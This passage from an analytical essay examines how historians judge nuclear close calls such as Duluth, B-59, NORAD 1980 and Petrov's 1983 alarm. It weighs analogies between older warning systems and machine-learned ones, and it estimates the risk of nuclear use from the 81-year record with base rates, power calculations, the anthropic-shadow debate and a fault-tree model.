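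The same thing could easily happen with nuclear history. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, Bell and Macdonald describe the theory of the "nuclear revolution", which holds that nuclear weapons discourage escalation at every level of a crisis. A scholar who accepts this theory has a reason to doubt that any alarm came close to causing a war, while someone who has predicted disaster for years has a reason to believe that one did. Tetlock's results can't show which of them is right. Because he could not assign beliefs to experts at random, his results are also stronger evidence of a correlation than of a cause.

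Open-minded experts can also misjudge close calls. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts how likely it was that the Cuban missile crisis would have ended more violently. The experts gave higher probabilities when "a more violent ending" was divided into specific versions, such as conventional and nuclear fighting, even though these covered the same possibilities. Experts who were more open to alternatives were more prone to this inflation. A story of how a war might have started can therefore persuade people simply because it is detailed.

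The Duluth list can mislead in the other direction. An analyst who assigned a one in ten chance to each of five steps would get 1 in 100,000. If the analyst split the same events into ten steps and still gave each a one in ten chance, the estimate would fall to 1 in 10 billion, even though the analyst had learned nothing new about 1962.

### How near misses encourage risk

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley examined how near misses affect the people responsible for a risk. In one experiment, participants judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission succeeded, others that a fault destroyed it, and others that the fault occurred but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version. Participants rated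 him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success.

*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, describes another experiment, in which participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm. A storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. The researchers told half of the participants that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others. Both groups knew the chance of failure, but the first was more comfortable with it.

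Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin also found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Tertrais and Chatham House differ in much the same way, and their descriptions of the same facts can encourage opposite habits.

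Participants in these experiments were not launch officers, and nobody would have died if the rover had broken, so the results don't prove that nuclear forces become careless after a false alarm. But they make it easier to believe Marshall Shulman's complaint in 1979 that American officials had grown complacent about false alerts. They also suggest that if new warning software made several errors that officers caught, its users might remember only that nothing bad had happened.

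### What a single incident can teach

In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), the organisation theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz ask how people can learn from events too rare for statistics. They suggest studying each event in detail, collecting the views of many observers, and examining hypothetical events and "near-histories", which are events that almost happened. The same circumstances could have produced many different events, so a historian who studies only the one that occurred may learn more about chance than about the circumstances.

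A single close call can reveal a mechanism and prove that something is possible, but it reveals very little about frequency. After one faulty chip caused the June 1980 false alarm, investigators found weaknesses in the line tests, the displays and SAC's standing orders, and they didn't need a second incident to fix them. But they could not learn from this one case how often a chip would fail, or whether a different crew would have noticed the mismatched numbers.

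March, Sproull and Tamuz point out that each time a pilot avoids a collision, it is evidence both that collisions are a threat and that pilots can avoid them. Collecting more opinions doesn't necessarily help, because observers with the same training may all agree on a mistaken lesson. An organisation can become confident in a story simply because everyone in it tells it the same way.

Aviation has partly solved the problem of judging close calls by collecting many reports of them. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its pilot misunderstood an ambiguous response from air traffic control. Another airline had already warned its own pilots about a similar near miss but had not told other airlines. Since 1976, an American reporting system has collected confidential accounts of such incidents from pilots, cabin crew and controllers. Investigators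 can compare many near misses with actual crashes to find out which kinds of error tend to be fatal.

Nuclear analysts have neither the open reports nor the crashes. Political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a fuller list of close calls could still help establish a lower limit on the danger, because the true number of incidents is presumably higher than the public number. This reasoning works well for counting incidents, but a lower limit on the risk of nuclear use also requires estimating how likely each incident was to lead to nuclear use, which again requires a counterfactual.

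### Tests for a claim that something nearly happened

Historians cannot observe what would have happened, but they can reject careless claims about it. In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Tetlock and Aaron Belkin recommend altering as little of the historical record as possible. A fair claim changes only one fact, and one that could easily have been different. At Duluth, the base commander's call might have failed to get through, but a pilot would have destroyed a bomber with a nuclear weapon only if several facts had been different.

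The claim should also state who would have acted next and what they would have done. "The alarm almost caused a war" leaves out the people whose decisions would have come between the alarm and the war.

Finally, there should be evidence that the alternative was really open, such as a drafted order, a recorded argument, or someone in a similar position who acted differently. This is easier to show for equipment than for a decision like Arkhipov's, which can't be repeated. When an American bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs were no longer preventing an explosion, leaving a single switch to prevent it. Engineers can test a switch of that type a thousand times to see how often it fails.

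| Incident | Smallest change | Next step | Evidence for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duluth, 1962 | The commander's call fails | Fighters may take off, and controllers try to recall them | Good for a take-off, very thin for a nuclear shot |
| B-59, 1962 | Arkhipov sails in another submarine | The captain decides whether to fire | His reported intention, mostly from late recollections |
| NORAD, June 1980 | The chip sends every post the same plausible numbers | Officers check the sensors | Good, because officers did exactly this in November 1979 |
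| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Petrov reports a real attack | His superiors assess the report | No public record of how they would have responded |

B-59 ranks as the most dangerous of the four because so little else had to happen after the change for a nuclear weapon to explode, although the evidence for it is weaker than for the NORAD case. The 1983 alarm is the hardest to judge because most of the danger depends on the Soviet leadership, whose likely reaction is unknown.

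Petrov's case is a poor basis for the popular thought experiment of replacing him with a computer, because the outcome depends on many details of the replacement. Someone must specify which program it is, what data it was built on, whether it receives the ground radar readings, and whether it can launch missiles or only report to the same superiors. A simple program that passed on every alarm rated "highest" would have reported an attack, while one with a rule that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles would have reported a false alarm, as Petrov did.

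## How should lessons from older technologies be carried over to AI?

People who cite Petrov's false alarm as a warning about AI are arguing by analogy. They reason that the Soviet satellite system reported an attack that was not happening, and that a modern system, which resembles it in some ways, might do the same. Since there is no AI case to study, most claims about how AI would affect a crisis depend on comparisons like this one, which vary widely in quality.

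### How an argument from analogy works

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes the basic form of an argument by analogy. If one case, the source, resembles another, the target, in known ways, and the source has some further feature, then the target probably has that feature or something like it. Thomas Reid used this form in 1785 to argue that other planets might have life, since, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

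The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an argument by analogy. The positive analogy is the features the two cases are known to share, and the negative analogy is their known differences. The neutral analogy is the features of the familiar case that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the new one. The conclusion always concerns this last group, because there is nothing to infer about features already known to be shared or different.

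In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse put the two cases in an analogy side by side in a table. The rows show what the cases have in common, and the columns show how the features of each case depend on each other. Hesse thought this dependence mattered more than people realised. She required it to be causal, so that the shared features help to produce the feature being inferred. She also rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack something essential to the cause. Reid's argument is weak by this test because he had no evidence that having a moon helps a planet to support life.

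Without such a link, even many similarities may prove nothing. Peter Achinstein, another philosopher, pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often live in groups, but nobody would conclude from this that lines of the same length also live in groups.

Bartha thinks Hesse's causal requirement is on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory. Pointed metal attracted that electricity, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning, although he could not explain why. He called for an experiment to test the prediction. Nuclear analysts can list as many similarities between an older technology and AI, but they can't run the experiment, so they have more reason than Franklin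 did to insist on a known cause.

*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* explains that Bartha's "articulation model" focuses on the relations within each case instead of the resemblance between cases. Someone using the model must state exactly how the source case's features led to the result, then look for reasons why the same connection might not hold in the target case. This still takes judgement. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogy has no universal formula, so the strength of an analogy depends mostly on the facts of each case.

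A useful comparison with the 1983 false alarm would identify its cause, not just note that both systems use infrared satellites. Oko's designers had not properly allowed for glare from clouds, so the system classified the glare as the closest match it had, a rocket. Any program that has to classify every input could fail in the same way if its builders can't foresee every condition. This is a good reason to investigate how a machine-learned system handles conditions its builders missed, but it doesn't show how often such a system would fail.

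### How leaders choose comparisons

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught American officials at Harvard how to use history. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), they advised officials to write down what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. For any past case that comes to mind, officials should then list how it resembles the present and how it differs.

In 1976, a soldier at an American army base died of swine flu, and officials thought of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but no pandemic came. Listing the differences between 1976 and 1918 could not have predicted that, but it might have shown officials how much of their alarm came from a single comparison.

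In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how leaders use such comparisons by examining the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He found that leaders tended to pick analogies by surface resemblance and then hold on to them despite contrary evidence. The Korean War was the most influential analogy. In both Korea and Vietnam, a communist north threatened a non-communist south, but North Korea had sent its army openly across a border, while much of the fighting in South Vietnam was an insurgency. George Ball, a senior State Department official, had set out such differences in a 1964 memo. His colleagues read it and went to war anyway, so Neustadt and May's method can improve an argument without changing the decision.

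Experts make the same mistake. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin (2026) finds it in the work of Thomas Schelling, the economist who did much to develop the theory of strategic stability. Schelling and his colleagues feared a nuclear "bolt from the blue", partly because of Pearl Harbor. But before that attack, the United States had demanded that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and give up its gains in China and Southeast Asia, and both governments understood that this made war very likely. The location of the attack was the main surprise for American commanders, who had thought the Philippines a more likely target.

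The strategists also believed that mobilisation timetables had dragged Europe into war in July 1914. According to Gavin, most historians now think political decisions mattered more. He accepts that the strategists' reading was understandable so soon after Pearl Harbor. A bad analogy can still lead to a true conclusion, and missiles that arrive in half an hour would put leaders under pressure whatever caused the war in 1914.

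Perimeter's nickname, "Dead Hand", invites the kind of comparison Khong describes, because "AI in nuclear command" also suggests a machine that launches missiles by itself. But most of the AI uses that armed forces are pursuing, such as sorting satellite images, share only that association with Perimeter.

### From Oko to a machine-learned warning system

The table below compares Oko with an imagined system in which a machine-learning program decides whether satellite readings show a missile. The program reports to an officer, as Oko did, and cannot launch anything.

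| Feature | Oko in 1983 | Machine-learned system | Does the lesson carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of error | Sunlight on clouds looked like rocket exhaust | Similar glare, plus false patterns learned from the examples | Survives: expect natural look-alikes |
| Training data | None, because engineers wrote the rules | Real launches from tests and wars, but only simulated nuclear attacks | Unknown: 1983 offers no comparison |
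| Unfamiliar conditions | Reported missiles and rated the warning "highest" | May also give a wrong answer with a high score | Survives: a confident report can be false |
| Tracing a fault | Engineers linked the glare to the positions of sun, cloud and satellite | Engineers can replay the data but may not learn why the program misread it | Weakens: a repair is harder to verify |
| Independence of checks | Ground radars used different physics | The same, unless one program merges the readings | Survives: confirm by a separate route |
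| Operator's judgement | Petrov found five missiles implausible and distrusted a new system | The program may already have removed implausible alarms, and a good record may build trust | Weakens, by an unknown amount |
| Time available | Minutes, with radar evidence arriving late | Much the same, because the missiles are no slower | Survives: the best check may come last |

The lesson about independent confirmation carries over best because it depends on the physics of the sensors rather than on how engineers program the computer. But machine learning adds a new way to lose this protection. Engineers might keep the satellite and radar programs on separate computers but train both on the same simulated attacks. If the simulation contains a mistake, both programs may learn it and then appear to confirm each other.

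The lesson people most often draw from 1983, that an experienced officer will notice when something is wrong, is much less reliable with AI. A program trained on realistic attacks might filter out an alarm showing only five missiles, the kind Petrov doubted, before an officer saw it. The false alarms that still reached the officer would be the ones that looked like a real attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old system produces 1,000 false alarms, of which 900 look absurd and 100 look plausible. Officers reject all the absurd ones and half of the plausible ones, so they believe 50. A new program removes every absurd alarm and half of the plausible ones, leaving 50. If officers again reject half, they believe 25, half as many as before, even though they now catch only 50 percent of the false alarms that reach them, compared with 95 percent under the old system. But if they trusted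 the program enough to believe everything it reported, they would believe all 50, the same number as with the old system.

The example leaves out any new errors that the program creates. It also ignores the effect of practice. In 1979 and 1980, American officers held routine conferences on doubtful readings several times a day. A system that produced fewer doubtful readings would give them less practice at rejecting bad data before a serious error arrived. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes how automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases and takes away the everyday work that prepared them for those cases.

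The comparison of fault-tracing is more mixed than the table shows. NORAD never managed to reproduce its 1979 error, whereas engineers who had saved a program's exact inputs and settings could usually reproduce its mistake. They could then retrain the program on pictures of glare, but they would have trouble proving that it had learned to recognise glare in general and not just the glare in those pictures.

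### Talmadge's three Cold War cases

Oko is evidence about how a warning system fails. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has done the most direct historical work on the broader question of whether new technology drives countries towards nuclear war. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, Talmadge (2019) examines what part technology plays in escalating wars that have already begun.

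Her framework separates different kinds of escalation. Leaders may deliberately make a war more intense (vertical escalation) or spread it to new places (horizontal escalation). They may also escalate inadvertently, for example if a technology makes both sides think they must strike first. For each kind, technology could play one of two roles:

- As an independent cause, it produces escalation that leaders would otherwise have avoided.
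- As an intervening variable, it stands between a political or military pressure and the escalation, and helps the first lead to the second.

Talmadge tests these roles on three groups of Cold War technology: nuclear weapons, precision targeting and the targeting of command and control (Grauer 2020, *Article Review 137*). The last two look like plausible independent causes, because accurate missiles could tempt a country to destroy its rival's weapons in their silos, and a threat to command posts could make leaders fear losing the ability to retaliate.

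The nuclear case concerns MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy that relied on massive nuclear retaliation. Talmadge found that the threats diminished as the weapons improved, the reverse of what we would expect if technology had driven escalation. According to South Asian Voices, a website on South Asian security, NATO adopted the strategy when the technology for carrying it out was still rudimentary. By the time the forces could do what MC 48 required, policymakers had become more cautious about escalation.

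Across the three cases, Talmadge concludes that technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient. According to Grauer, she found that the new capabilities rarely created incentives to escalate on their own. Political and military leaders had chosen to develop them, and they could then speed up pressures that came from elsewhere.

Removing a necessary condition can prevent an outcome even if that condition rarely causes the outcome by itself. A fire can't burn without oxygen, for example, though oxygen rarely starts one. Similarly, if AI-based tracking made a leader's existing wish to strike first look achievable, the tracking would be only an intervening variable, but restricting it might still prevent a war.

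An analyst can also make politics the real cause by definition, because people choose to build every weapon and so a political decision can always be found earlier in the chain. The MC 48 case avoids this problem because it depends on timing, which could have turned out the other way. But all three cases come from one rivalry. None ended in nuclear war, so they offer evidence about plans and pressures but can't show what finally makes a leader order a nuclear strike.

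Talmadge (2023), in *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, describes a wider study of past conflicts in which new capabilities first appeared. Her preliminary findings were similar, but they also suggested that where new technology did contribute to escalation, policymakers had usually intended it to, rather than causing it by accident or mistake. If that holds, the famous false alarms are a poor guide to the most common danger, which would be leaders deliberately using a new tool to frighten or defeat an opponent.

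The essay in South Asian Voices applies the 2019 framework to India and Pakistan. Pakistan used an old operational plan when it sent troops into Kargil in 1999, and the essay treats this as proof that nuclear weapons did not instigate the conflict. The plan's age does not prove this, because Pakistan carried it out only after both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and its generals may have expected the bomb to protect them from a full Indian response. The bomb would then have been a necessary condition for the conflict, which is compatible with Talmadge's finding but not with the idea that technology hardly mattered.

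In the essay's stronger example, from 2019, lacking the Rafale fighters it wanted did not stop India from bombing a target inside Pakistan. The essay also suggests that Cold War lessons may not fully fit the region, because India and Pakistan share a disputed border and are unequal in strength. Even a modest technical improvement could therefore make the weaker side fear a first strike.

### Does it matter who has the technology?

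Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, accepts that politics comes before technology and criticizes analysts for treating rival states as interchangeable when their goals differ. He argues that the United States and its allies are satisfied with the international order and would use a technical advantage to defend it, while Russia and China want to revise the order and would be more tempted to attack a neighbour. The United States might then intervene, and the resulting war could become nuclear.

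This leads him to the unusual conclusion that a technology could be dangerous without affecting nuclear forces, if it made an invasion of Taiwan or Eastern Europe look easier. The remedy would be to keep it from Russia and China while Western states invest more in it, instead of restraining everyone. He also rejects the usual "use it or lose it" argument as a false choice, because a leader who fears a disarming strike has many options besides starting a nuclear war.

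His main historical evidence is a count from the International Crisis Behavior Project, in which the Soviet Union started 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, soon after the article appeared, also fits his expectation. But the count shows who started the crises, not who would have used nuclear weapons in them. It also depends on when each crisis is taken to have begun. For example, the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962 after the United States had backed an invasion of the island and stationed missiles in Turkey.

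Gavin's account of the Berlin crisis is a more serious problem for Kroenig, because it shows that a state content with the international order can still take great nuclear risks to preserve it. In 1961 the United States was defending the status quo in West Berlin, which its conventional forces could not hold. Schelling advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons should serve to signal resolve, and that destroying the target was incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would answer with twelve, and someone would eventually decide to strike first in earnest.

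Gavin also questions whether controlling technology brings peace. He points out that the superpowers reached an understanding over Germany and Berlin in 1963, when the United States still had overwhelming nuclear superiority. He adds that relations worsened after the 1972 arms treaties, though he doesn't claim that the treaties caused this. Both sides kept to the numerical limits while building more accurate and more mobile weapons. He concludes that what states want may matter more than which technologies they own.

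Applying this to AI is also an analogy, and the method can test it. In the cases Gavin discusses, governments had weeks, months or years for politics to work, but a leader responding to a missile warning has minutes. Gavin's caution therefore carries over well to an AI arms competition, but less well to a false missile warning. The same limit applies to Kroenig's argument. If an American warning program misread a Russian test, the president would face the same false alarm however satisfied the United States was with the world order.

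### When the technology helps to form the judgement

One could object to both Talmadge and Kroenig that AI differs in kind from older technologies. In their accounts, technology helps or hinders leaders in pursuing aims they already have. Software that summarises intelligence, estimates an opponent's intentions or suggests responses could affect the aims themselves. A president who wanted to avoid escalation might read the software's mistaken assessment that the enemy was about to strike and decide to strike first. A historian would find a record of a deliberate political decision and might classify technology as secondary, even though the software had supplied the reason for it.

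The introduction to the roundtable that includes Gavin's article, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that new technologies in general are affecting stability in ways that undermine older assumptions of rationality and deterrence. If so, researchers can't simply add AI as one more weapon to theories that assume calm, calculating leaders.

AI may influence leaders' beliefs more than older technologies did, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. The KGB's scoring model was also meant to shape what Soviet leaders believed about the danger of attack, and intelligence officers have always shaped leaders' beliefs with maps and summaries. A modern language model can answer many more questions, in fluent prose that hides how uncertain the answers are. Several government offices might also consult the same model and mistake its repeated answer for agreement among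 experts. These are reasons to expect a larger effect, but they are not evidence that one has occurred in a crisis.

Some lessons can still apply to AI because they concern how people organise a technology. Grauer describes Jacquelyn Schneider's work on states that depend heavily on computer networks. If those networks rely on one vulnerable central system, its owner may want to strike before losing it, and the enemy may want to strike while the system can be destroyed. More dispersed networks reduce both temptations. An army that ran all its assessments through one AI system in one data centre would face the same conditions, so this analogy satisfies Hesse's causal test.

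Timing complicates even a sound comparison. In another article that Grauer reviews, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe use a formal model to find that growing investment in cyberweapons by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. If AI followed a similar path, a historian could draw opposite lessons from its early and mature years. Grauer also notes that researchers mostly study technologies one at a time, but armed forces will use them together.

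### The crises that technology calmed

Even a careful comparison can mislead if the past cases come from a biased list. False alarms leave evidence because people investigate them. But when technology correctly shows that no attack is coming, leaders may relax, and nobody reports that a war may have been avoided.

Suppose a technology causes 10 false alarms and on 100 other occasions reassures a worried government. Historians find nine of the alarms but only two of the reassurances. Judging by their list, the technology alarmed governments 4.5 times as often as it calmed them, when it actually calmed them ten times as often as it alarmed them. Adding more cases found in the same way would not correct the error.

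Faults frightened people during the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, but satellites and radars that detected nothing helped to calm those people. A list of "computer errors" would include the faults but leave out the evidence that technology also helped.

Photographic reconnaissance satellites are a larger counterexample. In the late 1950s many Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The first successful American spy satellite, part of the secret Corona programme, returned its film in August 1960. In June 1961 American intelligence still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. By September, with better satellite coverage and other new intelligence, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25. The revision came during the Berlin crisis, when an exaggerated fear of Soviet strength could have done great harm.

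Gavin, citing the historian John Lewis Gaddis, says that the satellite revolution dramatically reduced the danger of a massive attack without warning. A country preparing a large attack has to move forces, and regular photographs make those movements harder to hide. In 1972 the superpowers agreed not to interfere with each other's means of checking their arms treaties, including satellites. But for decades, the public record covered this calming effect much less well than it covered the frightening cases. Newspapers reported the false alarm of November 1979 within days, while Washington did not declassify the Corona satellite program until 1995.

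Reconnaissance satellites reassured Washington but helped make Moscow feel exposed. In October 1961 the Pentagon publicly announced that the United States was well ahead in nuclear strength, and many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to close the gap. Satellite photographs also showed American planners where to aim. Early satellites were too slow to help in an emergency, because their film had to return to Earth before anyone could look at it, and it was a U-2 aircraft that photographed the missiles in Cuba.

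Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, argues that some newer technologies could also be used to strengthen defences or ease the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. She thinks this is more likely when arms control limits the qualities of weapons and not just their numbers. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* gives a current example. Since 2022, analysts have been able to compare Russia's nuclear threats with satellite images to see whether its forces were doing anything unusual.

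To avoid the bias, researchers could list technologies or crises before anyone knows whether the effect was good or bad. For each technology, they would look for evidence that it reassured governments as carefully as for evidence that it alarmed them. An AI program that examined every new image of a missile base might calm a government, as Corona did, by showing that the missiles had not moved. But a president's advisers could look at a Corona photograph themselves, whereas if the program gives them only its conclusion, they have to decide whether to believe it.

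## What can probability say about an event with no cases?

Comparisons with Oko, Perimeter or Corona can suggest how AI might help to start or prevent a nuclear war, but not how often it would. To estimate frequency, analysts normally begin with a base rate, which is how often an event occurs in a defined class of cases, before considering the details of any one case. An insurer who knows only a driver's age can still set a price from the accident rate of other drivers that age. For nuclear war, the calculation has to start from a count of zero, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945.

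### Estimating a risk from 81 quiet years

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Suppose that in August 1945 every possible annual risk *p*, from 0 to 100 percent, seemed equally plausible. A risk of *p* would produce 81 years without nuclear use with probability (1 − p)^81. Weighting each possible risk by that figure and taking the average gives:

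∫ p(1 − p)^81 dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^81 dp = 1/(82 × 83) ÷ 1/82 = 1/83

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the result is about 1.2 percent a year. Adding two imaginary years to the record, one with nuclear use and one without, gives the same result.

One can also ask how high the risk could be before the quiet record became surprising. The usual limit is the risk *u* at which 81 quiet years would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

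(1 − u)^81 = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6 percent a year

| True risk per year | Chance of 81 years without nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year. But it barely helps distinguish a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 0.01 percent, and no number of years without the event can show that the risk is zero.

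The 1.2 percent estimate also depends on the starting assumption and the first year counted. Laplace's rule initially treats every annual risk as equally plausible, though few people in 1945 would have thought a 90 percent risk as plausible as a 1 percent one. Another standard starting assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives about 0.6 percent. The count also begins just after the only two nuclear attacks in history. Including 1945 as a year with nuclear use raises the result from Laplace's rule to 2/84, or 2.4 percent.

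Leaving 1945 out is a choice of reference class, the set of past cases that an analyst treats as comparable to the current one. Counting crises instead of years is another choice of reference class. With the 26 disputes in Kroenig's data, the 95 percent limit is about 11 percent per crisis, and with Morgan's 16 crises it is about 17 percent.

### Why a new technology breaks the calculation

Both formulas assume that the risk was the same in each of the 81 years and that events in one year did not affect the next. Neither assumption is true. October 1962 was far more dangerous than October 1996, and the 1962 crisis led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline, which may have made later years safer. An average over unequal years can still be useful if the coming years have a similar mix of high and low risk.

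A new technology gives analysts a reason to doubt that the conditions behind past crises will hold. In a foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, write that policy has kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but that AI is entering the sensing, warning and decision-support layers of nuclear command. If so, the odds in past crises may not apply to future ones.

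An analyst could start a new count in, say, late 2022. Four years without an event give a Laplace estimate of 1/6, or about 17 percent a year, and an upper limit of 53 percent. These numbers are high only because four years is little evidence. Keeping all 81 years gives a more believable figure, but it assumes that AI has made no difference, when the analyst is trying to find out whether it has.

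### How long it would take to see an effect

Perhaps we should wait and compare crises with and without AI. Suppose, using invented rates, that 2 percent of nuclear crises without AI end in nuclear use, and 4 percent of those with AI do. AI would then have doubled the risk of nuclear use.

Researchers planning such a comparison usually accept a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (the "power" of the test). These two requirements correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of cases in each group:

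n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

So researchers would need about 1,140 crises with AI and another 1,140 without it. At Morgan's rate of one crisis every two and a half years, the AI group alone would take 2,850 years to collect. By the end, about 68 of the crises would have ended in nuclear use.

If researchers knew the exact rate of nuclear use in crises without AI, they would need to observe only crises with AI. They would need about 480, which would still take 1,200 years. If AI raised the rate tenfold, from 2 to 20 percent, 44 crises with AI and 44 without would be enough. The 44 with AI would take about 110 years, and about nine of them would involve nuclear use.

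By the same arithmetic, nobody could show from the record that AI had cut the rate from 4 percent to 2. A government that deployed AI and then came through three crises safely would have learned almost nothing about whether the AI had helped.

### The wars that would leave nobody to count them

Another objection, related to what Pelopidas calls survivability bias, applies to any use of the record of years without nuclear war. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to calculate base rates, so people can look back only on histories without such a war.

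Let *P* be the chance of a war over some period, and *Q* the chance that the war, if it came, would leave nobody to study the record. Among the histories in which someone is left, the share that contain a war is:

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

Suppose *P* is 50 percent. If the war had a 10 percent chance of leaving no observers, 47 percent of the surviving histories would contain one, close to the true 50 percent. If it had a 90 percent chance, only 9 percent would. *Anthropic Shadow* (Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2010) makes the general argument, mostly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. It concludes that people who rely on observed frequencies will systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers.

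In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that nobody could discover in their own past a catastrophe that wiped out all life. But he argues against the claim that this biases risk estimates drawn from the historical record, just as studying only surviving companies would bias an estimate of how often companies fail.

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on whether survival counts as evidence. Suppose two theories seemed equally likely in 1945, one putting the risk of a war that kills everyone at 0.1 percent a year and the other at 3.6 percent. The chance of surviving 81 years is 92 percent under the first theory and 5 percent under the second, so if survival is evidence, it favours the lower risk by about 18 to one. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow might reply that any survivor would see a record with no such war under either theory, so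 the record cannot favour either.

In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and is still alive after they shoot. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, people can treat their survival as evidence of a lower risk, even though they could not have observed the alternative. The anthropic shadow is therefore a poor reason to discard the record of survival.

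The dispute matters less for nuclear crises than for asteroids, because most kinds of nuclear use would leave plenty of witnesses. More than 99 percent of humanity would survive a demonstration shot over the sea, or even a war that killed ten million people. On either view, the absence of nuclear use since 1945 is therefore evidence about how likely limited nuclear war is.

### A model of nuclear war by mistake

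Since the wars can't be counted, some analysts count the events that might lead to one. Engineers do this for nuclear power plants with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built one for a war between the United States and Russia in which one side launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The figures given here come from their June 2013 preprint, which differs significantly from the published version. The main path runs through the three American warning conferences to a launch:

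1. One sensor's report leads to a missile display conference.
2. A second kind of sensor seems to agree, which leads to a threat assessment conference.
3. The warning is convincing enough for a missile attack conference with the leader.
4. The leader orders a launch.

During a crisis, a single alarm that officers fail to explain in time might lead straight to the third step. Barrett and colleagues also include a nuclear terrorist attack that one country mistakes for a strike by the other. A false alarm leads to war only if every later failure also occurs, so the annual rate of mistaken war from each kind of alarm is the number of those alarms per year multiplied by the probability of each later failure. The total annual rate is the sum across all kinds of alarm.

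The shortcut depends on whether officers can explain an alarm before the leader must decide. If they take *y* minutes on average and the leader has *w* minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−w/y). Barrett and colleagues' most likely value for *y* is 3.5 minutes. For the United States in a crisis, their most likely value for *w* is about 20 minutes if the alarm suggests land-based missiles, which leaves a 0.3 percent chance that the alarm is unexplained. If it suggests missiles from a nearby submarine, *w* is about 3.25 minutes and the chance is 40 percent.

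The false alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983. Each year had between 43 and 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. One yearly total, 78, matches the number of conferences that Hart and Goldwater said were held in 1979 over a possible threat to North America, so the model apparently leaves out routine conferences, which were far more numerous. NORAD stopped releasing these figures in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues had to assume that the rates had not changed much by 2012 and that Russia's were similar.

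They took the frequency of crises from Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who had estimated one every fifty years by counting only Cuba. Their range runs from none to three in fifty years, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days. They then ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from its range, and obtained these annual probabilities:

| | Mean | Median | 90 percent range |
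|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch on a false alarm at any time | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders might do so only during a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The highest value is 350 times the lowest in the first range and 5,000 times the lowest in the second. Barrett and colleagues checked their averages against the 37 quiet years from 1975 to 2012, which give an upper limit of 8 percent a year. Adding the years to 2026 lowers the limit to 5.7 percent, so the highest results in the first row now look doubtful.

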